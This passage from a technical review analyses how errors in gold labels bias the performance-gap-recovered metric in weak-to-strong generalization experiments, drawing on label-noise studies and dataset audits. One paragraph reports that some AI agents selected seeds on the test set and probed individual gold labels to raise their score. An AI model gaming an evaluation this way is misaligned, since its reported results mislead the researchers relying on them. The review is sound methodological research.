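| 20% confusable-pair | −7.4 points |

Systematic errors did more than twice as much damage as random errors at the same rate. Each result comes from a single run, and a language model wrote all the original labels, so the effect sizes may not carry over to human errors. Khan and Misri also used the test items to choose the tempting options, which may have exaggerated the difference between systematic and random errors.

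*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) explains why such errors persist. A model trained on imperfect labels learns the probability that the label is "yes". This differs from the probability that "yes" is true by the chance of a false "yes" minus the chance of a false "no", and more data doesn't remove the difference. Random errors mostly affect the model's confidence. If "yes" is true with probability 0.9 and 6% of labels are randomly flipped, the model learns 0.852 and still answers "yes". Khan and Misri's models also became underconfident in every run with corrupted labels. Systematic errors can change the answer itself. If 70% of the labels are wrong on items with a misleading phrase, a model that predicts the labels as well as possible will be wrong on all of those items.

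In a weak-to-strong experiment, errors in the supervisor's training labels make the supervisor weaker, but this isn't a measurement problem in itself. The experiment needs a fallible supervisor, and performance gap recovered (PGR) measures improvement from that supervisor's actual performance. Errors in the ceiling model's training labels, however, inflate PGR by making the ceiling less accurate.

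Systematic errors affect the ceiling twice, in opposite directions. Take the earlier case in which the ceiling is 90% accurate and matches 70% of the wrong labels. Suppose that the same model, trained on true labels, would match only 30% of them and do equally well on everything else. It would be right on another 2.4% of the test items, so its true accuracy would be 92.4%. But its measured accuracy would fall from 92.4% to 90.0%, because the gold labels would mark those extra right answers as wrong. With the same supervisor and student as before, the experiment has four possible PGRs:

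| | Scored on gold labels | Scored on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling trained on gold labels | 0.678 | 0.867 |
| Ceiling trained on true labels | 0.787 | 0.747 |

If the ceiling is meant to represent everything the strong model knows, the target PGR is 0.747. The usual experiment gives 0.678. Correcting only the test labels gives 0.867, which is further from the target, because the ceiling model learned the annotators' mistakes and still makes them, but they are now scored as errors. Re-scoring an old experiment on corrected test labels, as one could do with ImageNet, would therefore isolate the effect of the test labels but might not give a better PGR.

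### Sampling error when the gap is small

Even with perfect labels, PGR depends on which items happen to be in the test set. An accuracy *A* measured on *n* items has a standard error of √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*), which is about one percentage point for Khan and Misri's 1,065 items at an accuracy of about 87%. PGR combines three such accuracies and divides by the gap, so a narrow gap magnifies the uncertainty.

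All three models answer the same items, and their scores tend to rise and fall together, which helps. To take this into account, let s, c and w be 1 if the student, ceiling and supervisor match the gold label on an item and 0 if they don't. For each item, compute

z = s − PGR × c − (1 − PGR) × w

The standard error of PGR is then approximately the standard deviation of z divided by (gap × √*n*). For 2,000 test items, supervisor, student and ceiling accuracies of 75%, 88% and 90%, and a student and ceiling that give different answers on a tenth of the items, it is between 0.04 and 0.05. The measured PGR is 0.87, but the underlying value could easily be 0.8 or 0.95. If the supervisor were much better, so that the gap was 3 points instead of 15, the standard error would be at least 0.2 and the result would mean very little. The approximation becomes unreliable when the gap is not much larger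 than its own standard error. Resampling the test items many times and recomputing PGR is then safer, though no method can estimate PGR precisely when the gap is so uncertain.

Random label errors make the PGR estimate less precise, although they don't change it on average. On a yes/no task, label errors don't affect how often the models disagree with each other, so the spread of z stays the same while the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the error rate. With 6% random errors, the standard error grows by 14%, and the experiment needs 29% more test items to be as precise as it would be with correct labels.

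Burns and colleagues tested on 5,000 chess puzzles. For the language tasks, they usually report the median performance gap recovered (PGR) over 22 datasets, which keeps one dataset with a tiny gap from dominating the result. But the median doesn't remove a bias that most of the datasets share. Wen and colleagues chose two models with a substantial performance gap, which keeps the denominator of PGR away from zero.

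The usual error bars also treat the gold labels as fixed. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker tested that assumption by repeating Northcutt and colleagues' relabeling for nine test sets. In three of them, the majority vote of five workers had zero reliability, so a new vote was no better than chance at reproducing the old one. These sets contain especially hard-to-label items, so whole datasets should be much more stable. But a PGR that depends on a few dozen hard items could change if new annotators labeled them.

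Searching for the best result adds another upward bias. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents trained students with many random seeds and kept whichever scored best on the test set. If the PGR of equally good students has a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 will score about 0.09 above their average. Some of that gain may come from matching wrong labels by chance. Agents also worked out individual gold labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether PGR rose. On a mislabeled item, PGR rises when the agent switches from the correct answer to the wrong one in the gold labels.

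### More labels or better labels

Someone who can pay for 1,500 human labels could label 1,500 test items once, or label 500 items three times and take the majority answer. The second option gives more accurate labels, and many dataset makers choose it. Dorner and Hardt prove that the first is better for finding out which of two yes/no classifiers is more accurate, provided the budget is large enough and some assumptions hold.

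Their calculation for three labels shows why. If each label is right with probability *q*, the expected measured gap between the classifiers is 2*q* − 1 times the true gap. Taking a majority of three multiplies this factor by 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1.5. Labeling three times as many items instead divides the sampling error by √3, or about 1.73. When labels are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, which multiplies the measured gap by only 1.32.

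The same reasoning applies to PGR when the label errors are independent of the models' mistakes, as follows from the standard error formula above. If individual labels are 80% accurate, the standard error of PGR is about a quarter smaller with 1,500 single labels than with 500 majority votes.

Dorner and Hardt's assumptions matter more for weak-to-strong experiments than for most comparisons. Dorner and Hardt assume that an annotator is more likely to be right than wrong on each item, and that annotators err independently. They define the true label as the one most of the annotator population would give, so a misreading that most annotators share would count as the truth.

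They also assume that the labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. Suppose only the better classifier is right on 6% of the items and only the worse one on 4%. If 75% of the labels are correct in the first group and 95% in the second, the expected measured gap is 0.5 × 6 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.6 points. The worse classifier is then expected to score higher, and a larger test set makes this wrong ranking more likely. Dorner and Hardt give the example of a worse classifier that was trained on part of the test set. A strong ceiling trained on the same annotators' labels could have a milder form of this advantage.

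The proof also assumes that label errors are not spread too unevenly, since majority votes help little on items that most annotators label correctly. It covers only large budgets and two classes. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer and found no convincing exception. Even when the worse classifier had the more favorable labels, single labels did better than majority votes in two-thirds of the combinations.

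Dorner and Hardt make an exception for researchers who need a classifier's exact accuracy and not just a ranking. PGR doesn't require exact accuracies if all the gaps shrink by the same factor, but it does require more than a ranking. Knowing that the student lies between the supervisor and the ceiling shows only that PGR is between 0 and 1. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that model rankings carry over remarkably well from one dataset to another while accuracies don't, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that a PGR estimate is reliable.

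Dorner and Hardt still advise collecting several labels per item on a small sample before labeling at scale, to improve the instructions and the choice of annotators. For PGR, that stage may matter more than the size of the test set, because adding items reduces the sampling error but doesn't change the bias from unequal match rates.

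## Evidence that models learn human labeling mistakes

Models trained on human labels learn some of the mistakes in them and repeat those mistakes on new items. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which wrong labels from experts did far more damage than a similar number of simulated errors. But apparently no weak-to-strong experiment has measured how often the supervisor, the student and the ceiling each match the wrong gold labels, which determines the bias in PGR.

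The ceiling trains on gold labels, so it can learn human labeling mistakes directly. The student trains on the supervisor's predictions, so it can learn only the mistakes that the supervisor picked up from the gold labels and repeated in those predictions. The student should therefore repeat fewer of these mistakes than the ceiling, which would make PGR too low.

### Real mistakes and simulated ones

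In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) studied named entity recognition, in which a model finds the names in a text and labels each one as a person, a place, an organization or something else. They used CoNLL-03, a set of news articles whose expert labels were later corrected by other researchers. They finetuned a language model, XLM-RoBERTa, on several versions of the training labels and always tested it on corrected labels from other articles. To simulate errors, they randomly changed corrected labels at the same rates at which the real annotators had confused one type of name with another.

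| Training labels | Error rate | F1 on corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 0% | 94.0 |
| Experts' original labels | 5.5% | 89.8 |
| Simulated expert errors | 5.9% | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers' majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 |
| Simulated crowd errors | 41.3% | 72.4 |

The experts' mistakes lowered the model's F1 by 4.2 points, while a slightly higher rate of simulated errors lowered it by only 0.3. The error rates in the table are also differences in F1, so roughly three-quarters of the experts' error rate carried over to new articles. Real errors lowered F1 more than simulated ones in five of the team's six comparisons. The exception was a set of labels from automatic rules.

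The model mostly repeated mistakes about particular names. If a name had a wrong label in the training data, the model usually got it wrong in the test articles too. On names it had never seen, the model trained on the experts' labels did about as well as on names with correct training labels. It learned the real errors almost immediately but took longer to memorize the simulated ones. Stopping training early would therefore probably remove fewer human mistakes than experiments with simulated errors suggest.

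Some of the corrections to CoNLL-03 may have made a convention more consistent instead of fixing a plain mistake, and a convention is easier to learn. Names also recur across articles more than facts do across a set of science questions. Still, the result is relevant to the supervisor as well as the ceiling, because the team's model, XLM-RoBERTa large, has roughly half a billion parameters, about as many as the weak supervisor in EleutherAI's replication.

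Nahum and colleagues found a smaller effect when they finetuned models on the datasets they had audited. Performance improved by up to 4% when they removed or flipped training labels that contradicted confident predictions from their ensemble of language models. Part of this gain could come from the audit itself, since they used the same ensemble to select which test labels the experts checked.

### Items on which five people agreed

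An older result from GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, seems to show the same thing but is much weaker evidence. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) had five crowd workers label 500 test items from each task, except for one small task with 145, and compared people with BERT on the items where all five workers gave the same answer. According to Declerck and colleagues, systems scored lower on these items than on the full test sets in some tasks, which suggests that the systems had learned quirks shared by the training and test labels. Workers are less likely to agree unanimously on mislabeled and ambiguous items, so a model that had relied on such quirks would lose its advantage on the items that remain.

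But BERT's scores went up on most tasks, and its average rose from 80.5 to 83.5. Only two scores fell, and both drops have simpler explanations.

On WNLI, a small set of pronoun puzzles, BERT fell from 65.1% to 59.3%. BERT and another model, BigBird, had also both scored exactly 65.1% after training on only 500 examples. No system at the time could beat a constant guess on this task, so BERT was probably giving the same answer to every item. In that case, its score would fall if that answer was less common among the unanimous items.

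The other drop was on STS-B, where models rate how similar two sentences are. BERT's Spearman correlation with the gold ratings fell from 86.5 to 82.3, but its Pearson correlation rose from 87.6 to 95.8. Spearman compares only the order of the items, while Pearson uses the ratings themselves. People probably agree most often on pairs that are nearly identical or completely unrelated. Many of those pairs have almost the same gold rating, so their exact order means little.

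People's average rose more than BERT's, from 87.1 to 93.7. BERT may have learned to predict labels on unclear items where people had struggled, but those labels were not necessarily wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that a model can learn from the training set which answer most annotators give, while a person reports their own judgment. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some pedants and officials have argued for yes. A model that always predicts the popular answer can outscore any single annotator on such items without learning any labeling mistakes.

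The most suggestive result is on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. On items where all five workers agreed, they contradicted the gold label 10.6% of the time, while BERT contradicted it only 7.5% of the time. BERT must therefore have matched at least 29% of the gold labels that all five workers rejected, which is at least 3.1% of these items.

BERT's advantage on QQP came from training on the dataset's labels. It scored 77.8% after 1,000 examples and 89.3% after all 364,000, compared with 80.4% for the new workers. It may have learned the original labelers' mistakes, or a definition of "the same question" that the new workers didn't know. Nangia and Bowman report that they couldn't write short instructions that matched the labels. The numbers are also small, since there were at most 500 items, and 3.1% of 500 is about 15.

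Two of the nine GLUE tasks, CoLA and SST-2, are also used in weak-to-strong experiments. On SST-2, the five workers never unanimously contradicted a gold label, so there was no sign of plainly wrong labels for BERT to learn.

Declerck and colleagues also describe a pattern in CommitmentBank, another inference dataset. If the first text contains a claim after a phrase such as "I don't think", the claim is usually labeled as contradicted. In one item, a speaker doesn't think "they should abolish it", and the claim "they should abolish it" has that label. Declerck and colleagues object that not believing a claim doesn't make it false. These labels are defensible if they are meant to show what the speaker believes. Otherwise, they are systematic errors that a model could easily learn from a few words.

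### Large and small image classifiers

If learning human mistakes takes capacity, larger models should repeat more of them. Northcutt and colleagues tested this with 34 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Correcting the validation labels hardly changed the overall ranking of the models, but it almost reversed their ranking on the 1,428 images for which most crowd workers agreed on a different label.

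| Model | Rank on these images with original labels | Rank with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 1 | 29 |
| Xception | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-18 | 34 | 1 |

The overall ranking stayed the same because these images make up only 2.9% of the test set. To test the effect of a higher error rate, the researchers removed correctly labeled images at random. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels once originally mislabeled images made up about 9% of the test set.

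Arithmetic partly explains a reversal. A model can't match both a wrong label and its correction, so the models that match the most wrong labels will tend to match the fewest corrections. The larger, newer models matched more of the wrong labels, which is the finding that matters for PGR.

The choice of images may have exaggerated this difference. An image entered this set only if people preferred the class that the audit's ResNet-50 had suggested, so the set leaves out labeling mistakes that the ResNet-50 repeated. Models similar to the ResNet-50 would score well on the remaining images, and ResNet-18 is a shallower version of the same design. The team also reports the reversal on CIFAR-10, where the small VGG-11 beat the larger VGG-19. But the model that flagged those images was also a VGG network, and only 18 of the images had an agreed correction.

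A later relabeling of ImageNet by Volkov and colleagues, which didn't use ResNet-50 to select images, provides similar evidence. Scores rose much less under the new labels for models that relied on ImageNet's labels than for general-purpose models. ImageNet-trained models therefore seem to have learned something specific to the old labels, although this doesn't show that larger ones learned more of it.

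Northcutt and colleagues suggest two reasons why larger models might repeat more mistakes. Larger models may be better at fitting patterns in the training errors, or researchers may have chosen their designs because they scored well on the original test labels, some of which were wrong. They also mention that large models may be more sensitive to the change in labels between training and testing. Their experiments can't separate these causes. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the first would make the ceiling model match wrong labels more often than the supervisor does. The second could do the same for the student, which has the same design as the ceiling.

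### Equal error rates, different patterns

Burns and colleagues tested directly how the pattern of errors in the training labels affects the student. For each language dataset, they made several sets of labels with the same error rate as the weak supervisor's. They started from the gold labels and flipped one of these groups:

- items chosen at random
- the items with the longest prompts
- the items with the shortest prompts
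- the items on which the strong ceiling was least confident
- the items that the ceiling got right with the most confidence

They compared students trained on these labels with students trained on the supervisor's own predictions. PGR varied greatly, even though all the label sets for a given dataset were equally accurate.

When the label errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training because they learned the task but not the errors. When the labels on the longest prompts were flipped, students began to reproduce the errors very quickly. The result with a real supervisor's errors fell in between, as students improved at first and then increasingly copied the supervisor.

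In a more extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect", so the student could match the supervisor's labels just by copying the answer from the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The extra training term that rewards confident predictions raised it only to 0.046, compared with 0.8 on the original tasks.

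These experiments show that a strong model will learn wrong labels if it can predict them easily, but human mistakes are rarely that predictable. A model usually repeats a mistake only if it can identify a group of items on which most labels are wrong, as it could with the long prompts. The weak supervisors were also wrong far more often than most human annotators, which gave the students many more examples of each error pattern. None of the label sets contained human errors, although Burns and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments should ultimately study them.

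### What a student copies from its supervisor

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors on test items. If a student matched all of the supervisor's correct answers and none of its incorrect ones, their rate of agreement would equal the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement was often noticeably higher than that, so the students must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

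Human mistakes might not follow this trend. Burns and colleagues suspect that large pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited training data. But pretraining text contains much human reasoning, including common misconceptions. If a supervisor has learned such a misconception from the gold labels, a large student may recognize it more easily than an arbitrary error of a small model.

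The agreement figures also depend on the gold labels, because the researchers count a supervisor's answer as a mistake whenever it contradicts the gold label. Suppose a supervisor contradicts 30% of the labels, 5% of all labels are wrong, and the supervisor answers half of the mislabeled items correctly. Then 2.5 of the 30 percentage points, or about 8% of its supposed mistakes, are correct answers. A large student that gives the same correct answers would be counted as copying mistakes. Label errors of this kind would make larger students seem to copy more than they do, so they can't explain why larger students appeared to copy less.

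Students copy many more of the labeler's mistakes when they know less than the model that labels their data. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) finetuned small models to recognize names, using labels from large language models. On four datasets, the small model's F1 was within about three points of the labeling model's score, but 9 to 17 points below that of a small model trained on clean labels. A training method that ignored suspicious labels recovered only 0.8 to 2.0 points on average. Weak-to-strong students already know more about the task than their supervisors, and they typically recover much more of the gap between the supervisor's score and that of a student trained on clean labels.

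Nobody appears to have traced human mistakes from the gold labels through a supervisor to its student, but an invented example shows how many might survive. Suppose 100 test items have wrong labels because of a habit that the annotators share, and the supervisor repeats 60 of these mistakes. If the student copies half of those 60 and makes the annotators' mistake on a tenth of the 40 items that the supervisor gets right, it matches 34 of the wrong labels. A ceiling model that learned the habit directly might match 70. PGR would then be too low. But the student could match as many wrong labels as the ceiling if it had already learned the habit in pretraining.

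To measure these rates, researchers would need the three models' predictions on test items whose labels people had checked without using any of the three to choose the items.

### Four datasets with nearly perfect scores

EleutherAI's replication used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the strong model. EleutherAI excluded OpenBookQA and three of the ETHICS datasets because scores on them were nearly perfect, but it did not explain why the scores were so high.

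It measured performance with ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" item higher than a randomly chosen "no" item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All three models scored above 0.999, so each misordered fewer than one in a thousand yes/no pairs.

Such a score leaves almost no room for random label errors. Suppose a model separates the items perfectly by their true labels, but a share *e* of the gold labels in each class is wrong at random. If both labels in a pair are right, the model orders the pair correctly. If exactly one is wrong, both items truly belong to the same class, and the model has an even chance. If both are wrong, it always gets the order wrong. Its measured AUC is therefore

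(1 − *e*)² + ½ × 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 1 − *e*

With 1% random label errors, even this model would have an AUC of only 0.99. An AUC above 0.999 means that the four datasets have hardly any random label errors, that the models could predict the datasets' errors, or that something in the items revealed the labels.

People are unlikely to have labeled thousands of moral judgments with fewer than one error in a thousand. Learned human mistakes are also an unlikely explanation, because a model would have to predict nearly every mistake, including careless slips. The habits of individual question writers don't seem strong enough either. When Geva and colleagues told BERT who wrote each OpenBookQA question, its accuracy rose by only about four points. A half-billion-parameter model is also unlikely to have separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly by knowing the science, since the ten models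 that Balepur and colleagues tested averaged no more than 92% on OpenBookQA.

A flaw in the data preparation is the most likely cause. For example, the conversion to yes/no items might have formatted right and wrong answers differently or left the label in the text. Burns and colleagues included three of the four ETHICS datasets in the seven "representative" tasks they used to compare prompting with finetuning, which would be an odd choice if even their small models had solved them. EleutherAI must have excluded at least two of those three.

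The student's score fits this explanation. The student never trained on gold labels, but it would have learned the same giveaway from a supervisor that had found it. Training the same small model on the datasets' original files could check this. The giveaway would disappear if it came from a flaw in EleutherAI's conversion, but remain if it came from a regularity in how people wrote or labeled the items.

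## How a student more accurate than its gold labels is scored

A student that answers every test item correctly is marked wrong wherever the gold label is wrong, so its measured accuracy is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of gold labels that are wrong. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a perfect student scores 94%. A less accurate ceiling model can score higher by repeating the annotators' mistakes.

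### A student that makes no mistakes

Any model's measured accuracy is the perfect student's score with two adjustments:

measured accuracy = (1 − *e*) − own mistakes + copied mistakes

A model's own mistakes are its wrong answers on correctly labeled items, and its copied mistakes are its wrong answers that match a wrong gold label. Both are measured as shares of the whole test set. A perfect student makes neither kind, so it scores lower against the gold labels than the ceiling model whenever the ceiling model has more copied mistakes than own mistakes. This holds for any number of classes, as long as each item has exactly one right answer.

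In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 yes/no items, 60 have wrong gold labels. The weak supervisor is right on 75% of the items and matches half of the wrong labels. The ceiling model is right on 95% of the items and matches 70% of the wrong labels.

| | Right answers | Copied mistakes | Own mistakes | Score on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 750 | 30 | 220 | 750 |
| Perfect student | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 940 |
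| Strong ceiling | 950 | 42 | 8 | 974 |

The student's true PGR is 250/200, or 1.25, but its measured PGR is 190/224, or 0.85. Someone who saw only the measured figure would conclude that better training could still recover 15% of the gap, although the student has nothing left to learn about the task.

A researcher who chose between training methods by PGR would also reject this student. Suppose another method produces a student that copies 42 human mistakes, as the ceiling does, and makes 38 of its own. That student would score 944, for a PGR of 0.87, and the researcher would prefer it even though it is wrong on 80 items.

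None of this happens if the label errors are random. A ceiling that is 95% accurate would match only about 3 of the 60 wrong labels and score 896. The perfect student would still score 940, and its measured PGR would be the correct 1.25.

A perfect student ranks below the ceiling exactly when the ceiling's measured accuracy is higher than 1 − *e*. In Lang and colleagues' SciQ experiments the ceiling scored 93.4%, so a perfect student would rank below it only if more than 6.6% of the test labels were wrong. In the original ImageNet experiment the ceilings scored only 64% and 75%, and a perfect student would have beaten both easily. The problem therefore mostly affects datasets that strong models have nearly solved.

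A model that scores above 1 − *e* must have matched some of the human labeling errors, because correct answers alone can score at most 1 − *e*. The ceiling in the table is marked correct on 34 more items than the perfect student, so it must have matched at least 34 wrong labels.

### What a PGR above 1 shows

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) notes that researchers usually expect PGR to lie between 0 and 1. A measured PGR above 1 means the student matched more gold labels than the ceiling did. If the student also matched no more wrong gold labels than the ceiling did, it must be more accurate, because its lead came from correct labels. That condition is plausible because only the ceiling trained on gold labels, but it can fail if the student learned a common misconception in pretraining.

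A student that is truly more accurate than the ceiling may still be less accurate than the gold labels. For example, if 6% of the labels are wrong, the labels are 94% accurate. A student that is right on 91% of the items would beat a ceiling that is right on 90%, but it would be less accurate than the labels.

A student can also beat the ceiling for reasons unrelated to label errors. The ceiling is only one finetuned model, and the supervisor may be right on items that the ceiling gets wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 12 pairs of models on 15 of the tasks that Burns and colleagues used. On average, the supervisors scored 4.1 points higher than the untrained students, the trained students scored 7.4 points higher than the untrained students, and the ceilings scored 11.2 points higher. A model that got right every item that either the ceiling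 or the supervisor got right would have scored 14.1 points higher, which is a PGR of about 1.4. On items that the ceiling got wrong and the supervisor got right, students were right 42.2% of the time. The paper attributes this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, but some of these correct answers could be luck, since guessing would be right half the time on yes/no items.

Published cases of PGR above 1 exist, but none is good evidence of a student more accurate than its gold labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports PGRs of 120.5% on GSM8K, and 121.3% and 126.8% on MATH, a set of harder math problems. The student first trained on the questions the supervisor answered most consistently, then answered the discarded questions itself and trained again with its most consistent answers added.

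The margins behind these percentages can be small. On GSM8K, the student beat its ceiling by about 1.1 percentage points. On MATH, the student with a PGR of 126.8% solved 11 more of the 500 problems than its ceiling did. If the two had different results on 100 of the problems, a lead of 11 would be about one standard error. Shi and colleagues also tried several thresholds for discarding questions and reported the best result, which favors lucky runs.

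The largest PGR comes from a very small gap between supervisor and ceiling. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, one student has a PGR of 1,537.5% on a dataset of safety preferences. That figure is consistent with a student that beat its supervisor by 1.23 points and a ceiling that beat the same supervisor by 0.08. Another method in the same paper has a PGR of −1,315.4%. The gap can also be negative. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one supervisor scored 89.4% on a part of ETHICS where the ceiling scored 86.5%. The paper rightly treats PGR as invalid in such cases, because a student that beat both models would get a negative PGR.

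Students don't routinely beat the ceiling model, which is trained on gold labels. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (2024) tested supervisors of several sizes on CIFAR-10, and the students always beat their supervisors but never the ceiling model.

Tests that don't share the training labels' mistakes are more informative. *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025) describes models that detect shallow erosion channels in images of farmland. The researchers trained one model on labels from several vision-language models and another on labels from an earlier study. They then labeled a new test set. The model trained on the earlier study's labels did no better on it than the one trained on machine labels. The researchers took this as a sign that the older labels were flawed. It could also mean that the two teams distinguished gullies from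 ordinary furrows differently.

*Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that rate video quality. With the better supervisors, students roughly matched models trained on ground-truth ratings when the test videos resembled those models' training videos, and beat them on other kinds of video. This result would be expected if the models trained on ground-truth ratings had learned the habits of one set of raters. But the students had also trained on different videos, which may explain the result equally well.

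### Models re-scored on corrected labels

Whether a model is more accurate than its gold labels depends on the items where the two disagree. On a yes/no task, exactly one of the two is right on each of these items, so the model is more accurate overall if it is right on more than half of them.

Three audits have corrected a set of labels and then scored models on both versions. The table shows a strong model from each.

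| Dataset | Original labels that were right | Model | Score on original labels | Score on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four factual consistency datasets | 87% | GPT-4 | 73% | 83% |
| FOLIO | 57.5% | Gemma 4 | 50.9% | 74.2% |
| MALLS | 58% | Gemma 4 | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| HaluEval, 240 answers | 88% | GPT-6 | 86.7% | 98.3% |

All of these models were more accurate than their original scores indicated. GPT-4 was still less accurate than the labels, while Gemma 4 and GPT-6 were more accurate. The reliability of each result depends on which labels people checked.

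#### Factual consistency

The first row comes from Nahum and colleagues, whose experts corrected about 84 of 640 labels. The team re-scored nine models and reported improvements of up to 15%, which is the relative increase in GPT-4's ROC AUC, from 0.81 to 0.93. GPT-4's accuracy rose by ten percentage points.

Two of the nine models did not improve. Both were versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, that the team had finetuned on other items from the same datasets, with the original labels. The other seven had no such training. The two groups differ much as a ceiling and a student do in a weak-to-strong experiment. The formula for yes/no tasks given earlier can also be used to estimate roughly how many of the wrong labels a model had matched from the change in its accuracy.

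| Model | Finetuned on original labels | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on corrected labels | Implied match rate on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 73% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | No | 74% | 83% | 16% |
| Mistral v0.3 | No | 62% | 68% | 27% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | No | 52% | 55% | 39% |
| DeBERTa, first trained on inference data | Yes | 87% | 87% | 50% |
| DeBERTa | Yes | 76% | 73% | 61% |

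We calculated the match rates from rounded published accuracies, so each could be off by about four points. The contrast is still large. The better DeBERTa model was wrong on only 13% of all items but gave the annotators' wrong answer on half of the mislabeled ones. When the labels were corrected, its lead over GPT-4 shrank from 14 points to 4, and the plain DeBERTa model fell from second to eighth in the ranking by ROC AUC.

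Nahum and colleagues suggest that the finetuned models learned a skewed distribution of answers. On the items whose original labels were right, 36% of the texts were consistent with their source, and DeBERTa labeled 35% as consistent. On the mislabeled items, 58% of the texts were consistent, but DeBERTa labeled only 36% as consistent. It may have learned a general bias toward "inconsistent" rather than any specific mistake.

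The audit's design exaggerates some of these differences. GPT-4 and PaLM2 were used to choose which labels the experts checked, so GPT-4's low match rate is partly a result of the selection. The closely related GPT-4o gained nine points, while the unrelated Mistral and Llama models gained three to six. DeBERTa was not used in the selection, but its match rate could also be different on a more representative sample of label errors.

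In a separate test, the team used 1,600 machine-written summaries that both crowd workers and experts had rated from 1 to 5. They treated the experts' ratings as the truth and the crowd's ratings as the labels. Many datasets rely on labels of this kind. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash differed from the crowd by more than one point, the experts' ratings were usually closer to the models' ratings, regardless of how confident the models were.

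#### FOLIO and MALLS

The corrections in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* don't have this selection problem, because two reviewers went through every item in their samples. Each reviewed half, then checked the other's half. They initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct on 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, and settled these cases by discussion.

The task is to translate an English sentence into a logical formula, using a given list of symbols. A translation counts as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula. On FOLIO, the corrections raised the scores of three models by 11 to 23 points, and the best model gained the most. Gemma 4's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 2.5 points to 12.7, so the wrong references had hidden most of the difference between them. On MALLS, the gains were 16 to 20 points.

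The reviewers repaired the lists of symbols as well as the references, and the models got the repaired lists in the second test. For example, one original MALLS symbol stood for both working in the news industry and reporting on events, and the reviewers split it in two. Clearer lists probably make translation easier, so some of the gain may come from better translations and not just corrected scoring. Comparing 74.2% for Gemma 4 with 57.5% for the original FOLIO formulas therefore slightly favors Gemma 4.

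The original MALLS scores show a sign of this. Since 42% of the references were wrong, a translator that was always right could have matched only about 58% of them. Gemma 4 matched 66%, so it must have reproduced some of the wrong formulas. The original symbols may have led it to those errors, or it may make mistakes similar to those of GPT-4, which wrote the MALLS formulas.

The MALLS sample is only the first 100 items of the test set, and half of its sentences have more than one defensible translation. Gemma 4's score rose from 61.2% to 93.9% on the unambiguous sentences.

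#### JEV and GPT-6

In the third audit, correcting the labels reversed a ranking. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict with probabilities but no explanation, against GPT-6 and other models. One task was to decide whether a piece of evidence supports an answer. On 240 answers from HaluEval, JEV matched 87.5% of the labels and GPT-6 86.7%. After humans corrected 28 labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 98.3%.

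JEV originally led by only two answers. On a larger sample of 3,000 HaluEval answers, GPT-6 was already ahead on the original labels, by 88.4% to 87.3%. The reversal is therefore less striking, because the smaller sample happened to favor JEV. But the corrections did more than offset that chance advantage. They put GPT-6 ahead by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 5.0.

HaluEval pairs each question with a correct answer and one that is supposed to be false. On 26 of the 240 answers, both models contradicted the label, and the human reviewers agreed with the models on 24. In 23 of those 24 cases, the evidence supported an answer labeled false. These errors probably come from how the dataset's makers produced the false answers, not from annotators who misjudged them.

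The reviewers checked every HaluEval answer in the sample on which at least one of the two models contradicted the label, plus six on which neither did. This makes the comparison between JEV and GPT-6 fairer than if the reviewers had checked only the labels that one model contradicted. On the unchecked items, both models matched the label and so gave the same answer, which means that correcting any of those labels would change both scores equally and leave the 2.5-point difference the same.

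The same reasoning applies to GPT-6 and the labels. GPT-6 contradicted 32 labels. By our count from the published figures, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 28, upheld the label on 3 and couldn't decide on 1. GPT-6 was therefore about ten points more accurate than the labels on this sample, and checking the remaining items would not change that difference. The 98.3% may be too high, because six extra checks are weak evidence about the other 198 answers on which both models matched the label.

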